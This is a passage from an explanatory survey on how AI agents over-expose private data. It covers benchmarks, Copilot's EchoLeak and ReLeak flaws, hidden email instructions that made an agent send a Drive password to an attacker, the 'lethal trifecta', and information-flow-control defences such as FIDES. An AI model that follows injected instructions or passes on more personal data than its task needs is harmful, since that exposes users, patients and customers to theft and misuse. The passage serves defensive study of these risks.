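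The researchers surveyed 6,675 tools from MCP.so, an online directory, to see what people use agents for. They then tested AgentRaft on four agents they built, which had 233 functions in total. AgentRaft reported over-exposure on 319 of the 474 paths it tested, and people confirmed 295 of these, a precision of 92.48 percent. The researchers do not estimate how many faulty paths AgentRaft missed, because nobody can list every request a user might make.

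AgentRaft also tested five existing agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and Hermes. It found over-exposure on 759 of the 2,337 paths the agents followed, or 32.48 percent. The rate was 47 percent in social messaging and 10 percent in data analysis. When an agent over-exposed data, about 80 percent of the fields it sent were surplus.

All five agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the differences come mainly from the harness. The share of requests that led to over-exposure ranged from 11.67 percent for Claude Code to 33.60 percent for Codex. A developer can therefore reduce over-exposure considerably without changing the model, for example by passing on less of each tool's result. These figures do not cover Claude Code with a Claude model or Codex with an OpenAI model.

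People checked only representative examples of the 759 cases. If AgentRaft was as precise here as on the test agents, about 700 are genuine, or 30 percent of paths. A path counts as faulty if any one of five requests goes wrong; counted by request, the rate is 26.31 percent. Neither figure is a rate for everyday use, because both count all paths equally, however often people use them.

### What the vote can settle

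AgentRaft came closer to human judgement by having three models vote. Across samples from the four test agents, the vote matched human annotators on 934 of 961 fields. In the office scenario, where the researchers also tried each model alone, voting produced 7 mistakes, compared with 30 for the best single model.

However, the annotators applied the same strict test as the models, under which a field is necessary only if the task fails without it. Suppose the user asks for only a date and an amount, and the assistant adds an invoice number to the auditor's email. A judge applying this test would call the number over-exposed, although many accountants would include it to help the auditor find the payment. Voting among the three models only corrects mistakes that one of them makes alone, so it cannot correct a standard they all share or settle a question on which reasonable people differ.

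The test requests are also clearer than most real ones because they name the fields to send. With a request to "update the auditor on this payment", the judges would have to guess what the user intended as well as what the task needs, and a more generous reading would lead them to count less over-exposure. The finding is most secure for the worst cases, because hardly any reading of the requests would cover the passwords, login data and bulk personal details of customers that people found in the traces they inspected.

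### How an attacker joins two channels

In AgentRaft's tests, the user asks the agent to read something and send something. Prompt injection lets an attacker connect a source and a sink that the user never meant to connect.

An attacker places instructions in something the agent is likely to read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The agent reads it during an ordinary task. If the agent follows the instructions, it opens a private source that the task did not require and sends the contents somewhere the attacker can see, though each tool call may look normal on its own.

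This works because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in the same sequence. Special markers show where each part came from, and developers train models to give some parts priority. But nothing enforces that priority, as *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) points out.

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

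- The agent can read private data.
- The agent takes in untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
- The agent can send data out, for example by email, by loading an image from a website or by showing the user a link.

The clinic's assistant would meet all three conditions if it also read incoming email, since anyone can write to the clinic. Removing any one of them blocks the theft. Without access to records, the assistant has no patient data to leak. If it reads only material the clinic controls, an attacker cannot send it instructions. If it cannot send anything out, the data stays inside the clinic.

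Accidental over-exposure requires only private data and a way to send it. The auditor receives the card number even though no attacker is involved and every file belongs to the user, so keeping out untrusted content would not prevent it. Removing access to the transaction record or the ability to send email would prevent the accident, but would also make the task impossible. The clinic could protect itself from theft by having one assistant read incoming mail and another open records, but the second could still tell the physiotherapist too much.

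An attacker who can correspond with the agent may be able to extract data without giving it hidden instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes attacks that resemble ordinary collaboration. In one, the attacker makes a request through one channel and collects the answer through another, so a check that follows a single conversation does not link the request to the answer. The researchers tried three such attacks on an agent whose prompt contained detailed rules for checking identity and consent. Between 43.8 and 75.6 percent of the protected items leaked, compared with at most 3 percent under the attacks that the rules were written to stop.

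### Testing whether agents can keep a secret

Evertz and colleagues avoid the question of what is necessary by planting a secret string, such as a password, in a file or message and telling the agent to keep it secret. If *s* is the secret and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the agent's outputs, a leak occurs when:

*s* appears in some *a*ᵢ that the attacker can observe

A computer can check exactly whether a fixed secret string has leaked, but it misses a secret that the agent describes or encodes. The researchers present the test as a lower bound. An agent that cannot protect a fixed string is unlikely to protect information whose sensitivity depends on the setting.

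The study tested ten agents against 14 attack strategies in 20 scenarios involving everyday tools such as email and cloud storage. The agents were built from six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Every agent leaked the secret under at least one strategy, and existing defences reduced the leaks but did not reliably stop them. Connecting a model to tools could also increase leakage when there was no attacker.

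In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave two Llama 3.1 models access to Google Mail and Google Drive. A user asked the agent to summarize an email in which the researchers had hidden instructions. The agent was supposed to ignore the instructions, but in 198 of 200 attempts it fetched a password from Drive and emailed it to the attacker. The attack failed twice because the agent made mistakes in using the tools, not because it refused.

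The "at least one of 14" figure measures the worst case, which matters to a defender because an attacker can try all 14, but it is a poor guide to how often a typical attack works. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones resist attacks better. According to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has a sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a model it developed four months earlier.

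### Two rounds of attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Finished products have the same weakness. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's emails, chats and files. In January 2025, the security group Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, an attack that began with an email to someone at the targeted company. Willison (2025) explains that the attack made Copilot read private data and put it into a web address that led to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw and published an advisory that June that rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

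On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more attacks on the same product. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) summarises how they worked. The attacker sends an email, which the target does not have to open. Copilot retrieves it later when the target makes an ordinary request. The data then leaves through the address of an image, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot runs. According to Microsoft's documentation, the environment where the code runs blocks outgoing traffic, but the block failed.

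Microsoft patched the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, before the report came out. Simonovich's employer, Cato Networks, sells AI security products, so it benefits from attention to such flaws, but Microsoft's patches are good evidence that the flaws were real. Cato knows of no attacker who exploited them.

Willison notes that companies usually respond to these attacks by closing the channel through which the data left. Copilot's history shows the limits of that approach, since an assistant that can display images, save files and run code can leak data through many channels. Willison is also sceptical of filters said to detect 95 percent of attacks, because an attacker can phrase the instructions in endless ways.

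### Tracking data with labels

Another way to protect data is to label it when it enters the agent and check the label before anything leaves. In 1976, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed arranging security labels in a lattice, which orders them from less to more restrictive and gives any two labels a *join*. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Data may move only to a place with an equal or stricter label.

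Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain the labels that researchers now use for agents:

- *Secrecy.* Data is public or secret. Anything derived from both is secret.
- *Readers.* The label lists who may read the data, and the join keeps only the people on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Cy may read one file, and Ben, Cy and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cy may read a summary of the two.
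- *Trust.* Data is trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both is untrusted.

FIDES, a system from Microsoft that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, applies such labels to every step of an agent's work. In its basic form, the method works like this:

1. A tool returns a result with labels, either for the whole result or for each field.
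2. The harness adds the result to the context. If *c* is the context's current label and *m* is the label of the new material, the context's label becomes the join, *c* ⊔ *m*.
3. The model proposes a tool call. Nobody can see which parts of the context the model used, so the system gives the call and its arguments the label of the entire context.
4. Before the call runs, the system checks the label. An action with serious consequences, such as a bank transfer, requires a trusted label. A message requires that every recipient is on the list of readers.
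5. If the call fails the check, the system blocks it and informs the model, which can try something else.

A hostile email makes the context untrusted, so the system refuses the transfer whether or not the model recognises the attack or follows the email's instructions.

Labels help less with accidental disclosures. If only the user may read the transaction record, the reader check blocks the whole email to the auditor, including the date and amount. If the system checks only trust, the email goes out with the card number, because nothing untrusted has entered the context. Kolluri and colleagues let a message through if it passes either check, and Costa and colleagues explain that a disclosure from a trusted context "can be assumed to be intentional". AgentRaft's results are strong evidence against that assumption, since its agents sent more data than necessary even without an attacker.

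### When labels spread too far

Joining labels can restrict data that was never sensitive, a problem known as over-tainting. Suppose the clinic's assistant receives three messages in a row:

| Message | Its own label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staff request: "Tell the physiotherapist the appointment is now Thursday at ten" | Anyone may read; trusted | Anyone may read; trusted |
| The patient's record | Clinic only; trusted | Clinic only; trusted |
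| A web page with the physiotherapist's opening hours | Anyone may read; untrusted | Clinic only; untrusted |

The assistant now drafts an email that says "The appointment is now Thursday at ten". Every word comes from the first message, but the email gets the combined label of that message, the record and the web page. The email fails the reader check because of the record and the trust check because of the web page.

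Costa and colleagues measured the effect on task completion using AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
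| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Adding checks to the basic agent cut task completion by at least half in every setting except travel, where most tools could run in an untrusted context. FIDES recovered part of the loss in the other three settings by keeping restricted data away from the main model.

When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores it in a *variable* and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. In the clinic example, the record would stay in a variable, so the context would remain readable by anyone.

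Some tasks require the agent to know what a variable contains. For these, FIDES uses a separate model that has no tools, an arrangement Willison proposed earlier. The separate model reads the variable and puts its answer in another variable. If the main model has to act on the answer, the system can restrict the answer to yes or no, for example to whether an email contains a meeting request. A single yes-or-no answer carries too little information to convey an attacker's instruction. Hostile text can still make the separate model give a wrong answer, so a summary may be misleading even though the attacker cannot choose where it goes.

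With the checks on, no attack in the benchmark succeeded. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. The checks depend on correct labels. The researchers labeled every field used by the benchmark's attacks as untrusted, but a real clinic would not have a list of those fields. FIDES also works better with a stronger model. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised its completion rate on travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent, because o1 handled variables better.

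*Selective labels* address over-tainting more directly. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that estimates which messages influenced the model's answer, then regenerates the answer from only those messages. For the clinic's email, it would keep only the staff request, and the new draft would have that request's label. The result depends on whether the estimate includes every message that matters.

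Kolluri and colleagues instead let the user relax the trust label. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the agent can ask the user to endorse the email once rather than approve each job. They also give the agent the rules in advance, and it plans around them. On AgentDojo, earlier designs needed up to 1.9 times as many human decisions. They chose not to let users relax secrecy labels this way, because whether private data may go out depends too much on the situation. A person still has to approve each message that would send private data out.

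The filter in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* uses a separate language model, which never sees the conversation, to compare outgoing text with the protected records. A message that reveals nothing from those records can therefore pass even if the agent has read them. In the paper's tests, at most 3.3 percent of protected items leaked, and the agent was useful in 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the best alternative. The filter still relies on a language model's judgement, but an attacker has much less opportunity to influence it.

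### Flows that labels miss

Private data can affect what an agent does without appearing in anything it sends. Suppose the patient's record lists a condition that calls for longer appointments, and the assistant books an hour instead of the usual half hour. The calendar company receives no text from the record, but the length of the booking reveals something about the patient.

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, guarantees only that secret data does not pass directly into a place with a less restrictive label. Someone who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the data. A stronger guarantee would require blocking nearly every call to an outside service once the agent had read anything secret, which would make most agents useless.

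Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, a program that looks for such flows after the agent has finished. It examines the log for three kinds of connection between a source and a sink:

- *Reworded content.* The program looks for copied text, then compares meanings, first with the whole source and then piece by piece. This can catch a patient note that the agent rewrote as a polished memo.
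- *Influence on a decision.* If no content matches, the program replaces the source with a neutral result, such as "No relevant information found", and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the call.
- *Reuse in a later session.* The program stores the origin of each saved note with the note, so it can connect a report on Thursday to a document the agent read on Monday.

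For the clinic's booking, the program would replace the patient's record with a neutral one. It would then use a model to predict whether the assistant would still have booked an hour, because the program does not run the whole task again.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. Data or influence reached the sink in half of them. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES found 108 and raised 106. Among the 40 flows that passed only through a decision, NeuroTaint found 37 and FIDES 17. NeuroTaint's most common misses were flows in which the agent had paraphrased the content several times.

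The comparison favours NeuroTaint because its developers built the benchmark around the three kinds of flow it targets, while FIDES is designed to block risky calls, not to trace where their content came from. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a set-up problem than a failure to follow data. Without those four, it would have found 108 of 160 flows, still well behind NeuroTaint. On two older benchmarks, which measure unsafe actions instead of flows, the two systems scored almost the same.

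NeuroTaint works only after the agent has acted, so it cannot stop the agent from sending an email. It also needs a full log of the agent's work, including tool results and the model's reasoning. To find out whether the diagnosis had influenced a booking, the clinic would have to keep the diagnosis in the log.

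## How much each channel adds to the total

If a patient's diagnosis reaches the model provider, a log and a physiotherapist during one task, three channels have exposed the same fact. Each channel's leak rate includes that task, so adding the rates counts it three times. Any total depends on what is counted, which could be tasks, facts, recipients or some combination.

### Counting pairs in the clinic's case

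One simple unit of exposure is an unneeded field paired with a recipient who can observe it. Suppose the clinic rents its model, runs its own email server, and lets a software supplier read the harness's logs. The assistant reads the whole record, so all ten fields reach the model provider and, through the logs, the software supplier. It sends the calendar company the name, time, phone number and note about depression, and the physiotherapist the name, time and diagnosis.

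| Recipient | Fields received | Unneeded fields |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 10 | 8 |
| Supplier who can read the logs | 10 | 8 |
| Calendar company | 4 | 2 |
| Physiotherapist | 3 | 1 |

The number of unneeded pairs is:

8 + 8 + 2 + 1 = 19

But only eight distinct unneeded fields left the clinic, because the provider and the supplier received the same eight. The smaller number measures what outsiders could learn about the patient, and the larger one also depends on how many parties could learn it.

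The two counts respond differently when the clinic tries to fix the problem:

| Change | Pairs left | Distinct unneeded fields left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 8 |
| Filter the message to the physiotherapist | 18 | 8 |
| Run the model inside the clinic | 11 | 8 |
| Keep the unneeded fields out of the logs | 11 | 8 |
| Both of the previous two | 3 | 3 |
| Read only the name and the time | 0 | 0 |

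Reading alone reveals nothing to outsiders, so it has no row in the first table. But the whole total depends on it, because the assistant cannot send a field it never read. The over-reading that PrivacyPeek measured therefore matters, even though that benchmark doesn't count outside recipients.

The pair count is only an illustration. It gives a phone number the same weight as a diagnosis, and it counts the name and the time as necessary for every recipient. The software supplier can fix a fault without either, so a stricter count would give 21 pairs.

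*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar unit. For each task, it marks which tools may receive each private fact, then divides the number of forbidden disclosures by the number possible. The clinic has eight unneeded fields and four recipients, so 32 forbidden disclosures were possible. Nineteen occurred, a rate of 59 percent.

Dividing by opportunities makes long and short tasks comparable, but it can also lower an agent's rate without reducing exposure. If the clinic's assistant also sent a text-message company only the name and the time, the rate would fall to 19/40, or 48 percent, although all 19 pairs would still be exposed. The choice of which recipients to count matters even more. Hu and colleagues count only what tools receive, so they would find 3 disclosures in 16 opportunities at the clinic and leave out the provider and the logs, which receive the most.

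Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, made between 16.5 and 28.6 percent of the possible forbidden disclosures on 1,150 invented business tasks. The rate was higher in support tickets, at 51.4 percent, and in messages handing work to another team, at 34.8 percent. Both usually need only a status and a next step, but the models tended to summarise everything they had read.

### Three channels in the same runs

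AgentLeak, the benchmark by El Yagoubi and colleagues, measured several channels in the same runs, so their overlap can be measured. Its 1,000 scenarios are split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 private fields, and the task needs three of them. A coordinating agent delegates part of the work to a second agent.

The researchers ran the scenarios on five models from 2024: Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They excluded 21 failed runs, which left 4,979 traces, each the record of one run. A trace counts as leaking on a channel if at least one unneeded field appears there.

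| Where the data appeared | Share of traces (%) |
|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2 |
| Messages between agents | 68.8 |
| Shared memory | 46.7 |
| Any of the three | 68.9 |

The leak rates for memory, messages and output add up to 142.7 percent, more than twice the true total. Every trace that leaked in memory also leaked in a message or the output, so memory adds nothing to the total once those two are counted.

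El Yagoubi and colleagues also average the leak rates for the two internal channels, messages and memory, to get 57.8 percent, and report that internal channels leak 2.1 times as often as outputs. The share of traces that leaked through at least one of the two internal channels was 68.8 percent, whereas the average is not the share of any group of traces.

### Why the order matters

Checking final outputs, messages and memory finds leaks in 68.9 percent of traces, but how much the outputs add to that total depends on when they are checked. Checking the outputs first finds leaks in 27.2 percent of traces, and messages and memory then add 41.7 points. Checking messages and memory first finds leaks in 68.8 percent, and the outputs then add only 0.1 points.

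The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each part's contribution over every possible order. With two groups of channels there are two orders:

Outputs: (27.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 13.65

Messages and memory: (68.8 + 41.7) / 2 = 55.25

The shares add up to the total of 68.9, but they don't show how much closing a channel would reduce leaks. A perfect filter on final outputs would reduce the share of leaking traces by 0.1 points, even though that channel's share is 13.65 points. Similarly, filtering the clinic's email removes only one pair out of 19.

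The shares also depend on how finely one divides the channels. Treating messages and memory separately gives six possible orders of the channels instead of two. The calculation then needs the share of traces that leaked through outputs or memory, which is missing but must lie between 46.7 and 68.9 percent. Within that range, the outputs' share falls to between 9.1 and 12.8 points. Memory's share is between 18.8 and 22.5 points, even though every leaking trace would still leak if only memory were closed.

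El Yagoubi and colleagues found that audits of the output alone missed violations in 41.7 percent of all traces. Only 68.9 percent of traces leaked, so the audits missed about 60 percent of those that leaked. They describe the 41.7 percent as a share of violations, which understates their result. The share of all traces with missed violations also varied by field, from 24.6 percent in corporate work to 62.4 percent in healthcare.

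Channels in this experiment mostly duplicate one another, but steps can also depend on one another. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of a person who tells a friend something in confidence. The friend mentions it at a dinner, and a guest repeats it to the person's employer. The paper calls harm "compositional" only if every step is necessary, so removing any one step prevents all of the harm. Each step therefore adds all of the harm if it is counted last and none if it is counted earlier, so the Shapley value of each of the three steps is a third of the total.

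The clinic's excess reading and its sending expose unneeded fields only in combination, so the Shapley value assigns 9.5 of the 19 pairs to each. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility between the person who built the records tool and the people who built the rest of the system. The number of pairs that each change removes is more useful for deciding what to fix.

### Problems with the totals

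El Yagoubi and colleagues also ran each scenario with a single agent. They conclude that using two agents raises total exposure by a factor of 1.6, from leaks in 43.2 percent of traces to 68.9 percent. But they checked only the single agent's final output, although a single agent also reads records, calls tools and produces logs. Part of the increase therefore comes from counting more channels for two agents than for one.

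When Ngong and colleagues examined the intermediate steps of single agents, they found far more violations than in the outputs alone. Their figures suggest that the 43.2 percent is too low, but cannot directly replace it because they include excess data in the user's request and in tool results.

In final outputs alone, where the comparison is fair, the two-agent setup leaked less than the single agent (27.2 percent against 43.2 percent). The second agent may not be the cause, however. The researchers point out that the coordinating agent received a more structured version of the task, which could have shortened its answers.

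The 68.9 percent also leaves out channels that leak heavily. In a separate test with 100 scenarios per model, agents put unneeded data into tool inputs in 62 to 86 percent of scenarios, and logs contained it even more often. With samples this small, each rate could be off by seven to ten points. The final outputs in this test leaked almost nothing, compared with 27.2 percent in the main experiment, so the scenarios were probably not typical. The results are a good reason to expect a higher total, but we cannot combine them with the main figures to calculate one.

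There is a further problem with how the researchers explain their results. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks (the software that connects the agents), only 28 to 35 percent of runs leaked through messages. They attribute the difference from 68.8 percent to attacks, since the smaller test had none and half of the main scenarios did. But the main traces leaked about as often without an attack:

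| Main traces | Leaked through messages (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 69.3 |
| Weak attack | 70.6 |
| Strong attack | 66.3 |

Attacks therefore cannot explain why the rate doubled. A difference in the scenarios or the set-up is a more likely cause. The reported 79.9 percent success rate for attacks is also a poor measure of their effect, because an attack counts as successful if any private field leaks, and that happened in at least 69.3 percent of runs without an attack.

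El Yagoubi and colleagues take the similar rates of the four frameworks as a sign that all such software shares the weakness. But when Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 of the same scenarios on eight frameworks, using one model throughout, leakage ranged from 0.29 percent with Google's ADK to 43.38 percent with AutoGen. Four frameworks were above 20 percent and the other four below 1 percent. They seem to have counted individual events, not whole traces, so their rates are not comparable with the earlier ones. Still, a 150-fold spread is hard to reconcile with a weakness that all frameworks share equally.

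### What defences do to each channel

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested defences on a selection of scenarios without attacks. The table gives the share of runs that leaked:

| Defence | Final output (%) | Messages and memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 31 |
| Privacy instruction | 19 | 29 |
| Separate roles for agents | 22 | 28 |
| Output filter | 1 | 31 |
| LlamaGuard | 6 | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 8 | 29 |

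Meta's screening models, LlamaGuard and PromptGuard, work at the system's boundary, as the output filter does, so they had almost no effect on what the agents told each other. An organisation that installed the output filter and audited only outputs would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

In the first row, outputs leaked more often than the internal channels, which reverses the main result. The researchers explain that they chose tasks that involve more disclosure. That could explain the high output rate, but not why the internal rate was less than half that of the main experiment. The channel that contributes most seems to depend on the tasks.

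The study also tested an interceptor that checks messages and memory and masks any field the scenario does not allow there. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leakage from 31.5 to 2.4 percent, while leakage in final outputs stayed at about 8 percent. Task success fell from 78.6 to 73.9 percent, a loss of 4.7 points, though the true loss could be anywhere from 1.2 to 8.2 points. Most of the extra failures were in tasks where one agent legitimately needed data held by another.

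Task success dropped much further, to between 35 and 65 percent, when the researchers blocked all sensitive data from passing between agents in 50 other scenarios. The interceptor avoided this drop because the benchmark supplied a list of allowed fields for each scenario. The clinic would have to write such lists itself, and a list that left out the appointment time would stop the assistant from doing its job.

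### Larger units give larger rates

The share of cases with at least one leak rises when each case covers more tasks. The benchmark in *PrivacyFlow* groups tasks into sequences of about six, in which an assistant handles a user's email, calendar and notes over several days. Gemini 3.8 Flash had no detected violation in 89.5 percent of individual tasks but only 52.9 percent of sequences. For Kimi K2, the figures were 68.1 and 13.0 percent.

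Most of this drop is arithmetic. If each task carried the same independent risk, the share of clean six-task sequences would be:

Gemini 3.8 Flash: 0.895⁶ ≈ 51%

Kimi K2: 0.681⁶ ≈ 10%

These are close to the measured rates, so the agents may have been no more likely to expose data late in a sequence than early in it. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 10 percent failure rate per task for an agent that exposes data in nearly half of its weekly jobs.

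Counting distinct values instead of tasks avoids some overcounting, but the same value can still be disclosed through more than one channel. Ogundoyin and Ikram counted the different protected values that agents disclosed over 20 turns. Agents disclosed an average of 0.321 values per run through replies, messages, logs and files, and 0.089 through tool inputs and memory. The average across all channels was 0.349, less than the sum of 0.410, because the two groups overlapped. Tool inputs and memory therefore added 0.028 values per run that were not disclosed through the other channels, less than a third of their separate figure.

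### Weighting the pairs

A fairer total would give more weight to a diagnosis than to a phone number, to a stranger than to a clinician, and to a permanent record than to a temporary one. The simplest formula multiplies three weights for each unneeded pair and adds the results:

exposure = Σ (sensitivity × recipient × lifetime)

*Sensitivity* is the easiest to include. El Yagoubi and colleagues propose a weight of 1.0 for a diagnosis or a US Social Security number, 0.8 for a salary and 0.5 for a phone number. They never use these weights, because their traces record whether a channel leaked but not which field it leaked.

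Hu and colleagues report weighted rates, but the weights made little difference. On the invented tasks, weighting raised each model's rate by at most 2.4 points, and the only change in ranking was that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were almost level, swapped places. The small increase suggests that the models were, if anything, slightly worse at withholding the most sensitive facts.

*Recipient* weights are harder to justify. Li and Xu's weights, which depend on who operates the tool, are sensible for companies in general. But they cannot reflect that a patient may mind far more if an employer learns of their depression than if an unknown technician does. Contextual integrity depends on the norms of each relationship, which a single number per recipient cannot capture.

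*Lifetime* can change the result completely. Suppose the provider deletes its copies after 30 days, the supplier keeps logs for one year, the physiotherapist keeps email for three years, and the calendar company keeps bookings for five. Multiplying each unneeded field by the days it remains gives:

| Recipient | Unneeded fields × days | Field-days |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 8 × 30 | 240 |
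| Supplier who can read the logs | 8 × 365 | 2,920 |
| Calendar company | 2 × 1,825 | 3,650 |
| Physiotherapist | 1 × 1,095 | 1,095 |

The provider has 42 percent of the pairs but 3 percent of the field-days, and the calendar company moves from third place by pairs to first by field-days. Field-days are a reasonable guide to the risk of a later breach, which grows with time, but a bad guide to the risk of misuse by the recipient, because reading a diagnosis takes only a minute.

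Combining measures into one score can hide such choices. Hu and colleagues average five rates into an index: the basic rate, the weighted rate, the average rate per tool, the rate in free-text fields and the rate in the middle of the task. A single diagnosis in a ticket's description can count in all five.

On 1,000 tasks adapted from older benchmarks, Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, and therefore best, index at 15.81, compared with 16.75 for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 did better on all four component rates in the published table, so the fifth, the mid-task rate, must account for the reversal. Calculated from the index, that rate is about 28 percent for Kimi K2.5 and 39 percent for GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.5 also scored ten points lower on task success, and an agent that does less of the work has fewer chances to disclose anything. The researchers advise reading the index alongside its components and task success.

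### Facts that no single field contains

Counting disclosed fields can understate exposure when a recipient can infer other facts from them. For example, a list of medicines can reveal a withheld diagnosis. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) says that a loss of privacy may appear only when someone considers several components or interactions together. *Agents That Know Too Much* calls this composition, distinguishes it from inference based on a single response, and considers it the outcome that step-by-step controls address least.

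*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests whether someone can learn sensitive information by combining answers from several agents that each hold a harmless table. In one example, the first table links customer numbers to names, the second links those numbers to purchases, and the third covers insurance claims. Someone who questions all three agents can learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. Across 119 scenarios, the questioner succeeded in over 60 percent of the sensitive cases when the agents had only basic instructions to reason before answering. The questioner had a correct plan in advance, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

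An agent can also combine information from different sources itself. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant preparing an expense report. It finds a restaurant bill, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a web search about non-compete clauses. It then tells the user's manager that the user may be looking for a job. In 1,000 constructed cases, six models completed 98.0 percent of tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 percent.

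In these cases, each record that holds a clue also holds something the task needs. So reading less, which removes all 19 pairs at the clinic, would not help here unless the tools could return part of a record. As in MemJoin, the researchers built every case so that the conclusion was available, and they say their results do not estimate how often this happens in practice.

Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same effect in scenarios that were not designed to produce it. They checked whether a protected value could be recovered from a channel that did not disclose it, from two such channels together, or from the combined information of two agents. An automated judge reported 550 successes in 179,098 checks, but the researchers rejected all 550 on inspection. Most were wrong guesses or cases where one agent already had the value. This is good evidence that combining information added nothing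 to the total in those scenarios, but it does not rule out an effect for an agent that sees a person's calendar, purchases and searches.

An auditor can include inferred facts in a pair count by listing them as extra fields. The clinic would then count the diagnosis as exposed to every recipient of the medication list, even if the diagnosis was not sent. Knowing which inferences to list is difficult because they depend on what each recipient already knows.

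### How leaks are detected

The detection method affects both the total and each channel's share of it. Exact matching finds a copied insurance number but misses a paraphrase such as "she is being treated for low mood". El Yagoubi and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 labelled pieces of text. Searching for planted marker strings found 8 percent of the leaks. Adding patterns for items such as card numbers raised this to 18 percent, and adding a language model that compares meanings raised it to 93 percent. Ngong and colleagues found a similar gap between keyword matching and a model's judgement.

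Exact matching misses more leaks in replies and messages, which tend to paraphrase a value, than in tool arguments and memory entries, which often hold the value in its own field. An audit based on exact matching will therefore exaggerate the share of exposure that comes from tools.

El Yagoubi and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because their detector, which matches text by meaning, misses 7.4 percent of leaks. But it also flags 4.8 percent of harmless text, so the rates are not strict lower bounds. When one false alarm is enough to mark a whole trace as leaking, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of harmless pieces of text in the trace. If a trace had ten such pieces and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.952¹⁰, or about 39 percent. Most detected leaks are probably real, though, since an expert who reviewed 100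 of them confirmed 94.

The reported finding that 82 percent of leaks were paraphrases is also based on a small number of leaks: 18 planted markers, 24 structured items and 184 paraphrases, or 226 in total, whereas the main experiment had about 3,430 leaking traces.

Detectors need to be recalibrated for each system. AgentLeak's detector flags a leak when the similarity score exceeds 0.72. When Ogundoyin and Ikram applied that threshold to their own sample with a different judging model, it missed 19 percent of leaks, compared with 6 percent at a threshold of 0.50. Their sample contained only 32 leaks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

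### What an exposure report should state

A fair report on an agent would let readers choose their own way of counting. It would need to include:

- the tasks, the model, the harness and the tools, and whether anyone was attacking the agent
- every recipient, who operates it, and which recipients are inside the trust boundary
- the unneeded fields that each recipient could observe, and how long it keeps them
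- the number of distinct unneeded fields across all recipients
- the exposure that would remain after each available fix
- the share of tasks that the agent completed and refused
- the detection method, with its rates of missed leaks and false alarms
- the channels that nobody monitored

Data the agent acquired and data a recipient could observe belong in separate columns, just as Huang and colleagues distinguish selected items from recovered ones. Both columns need the same unit, but AgentPrivArena's figures don't share one.

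Producing such a report requires detailed logs, which can themselves expose data. In the clinic's case, the logs account for 8 of the 19 pairs. The clinic could run the detector on its own server and keep only the results, such as "diagnosis, calendar company, 3 March", without the diagnosis itself. It could not then recheck old results with a better detector, so it might keep the full text for a few weeks and deny the software supplier access to it.
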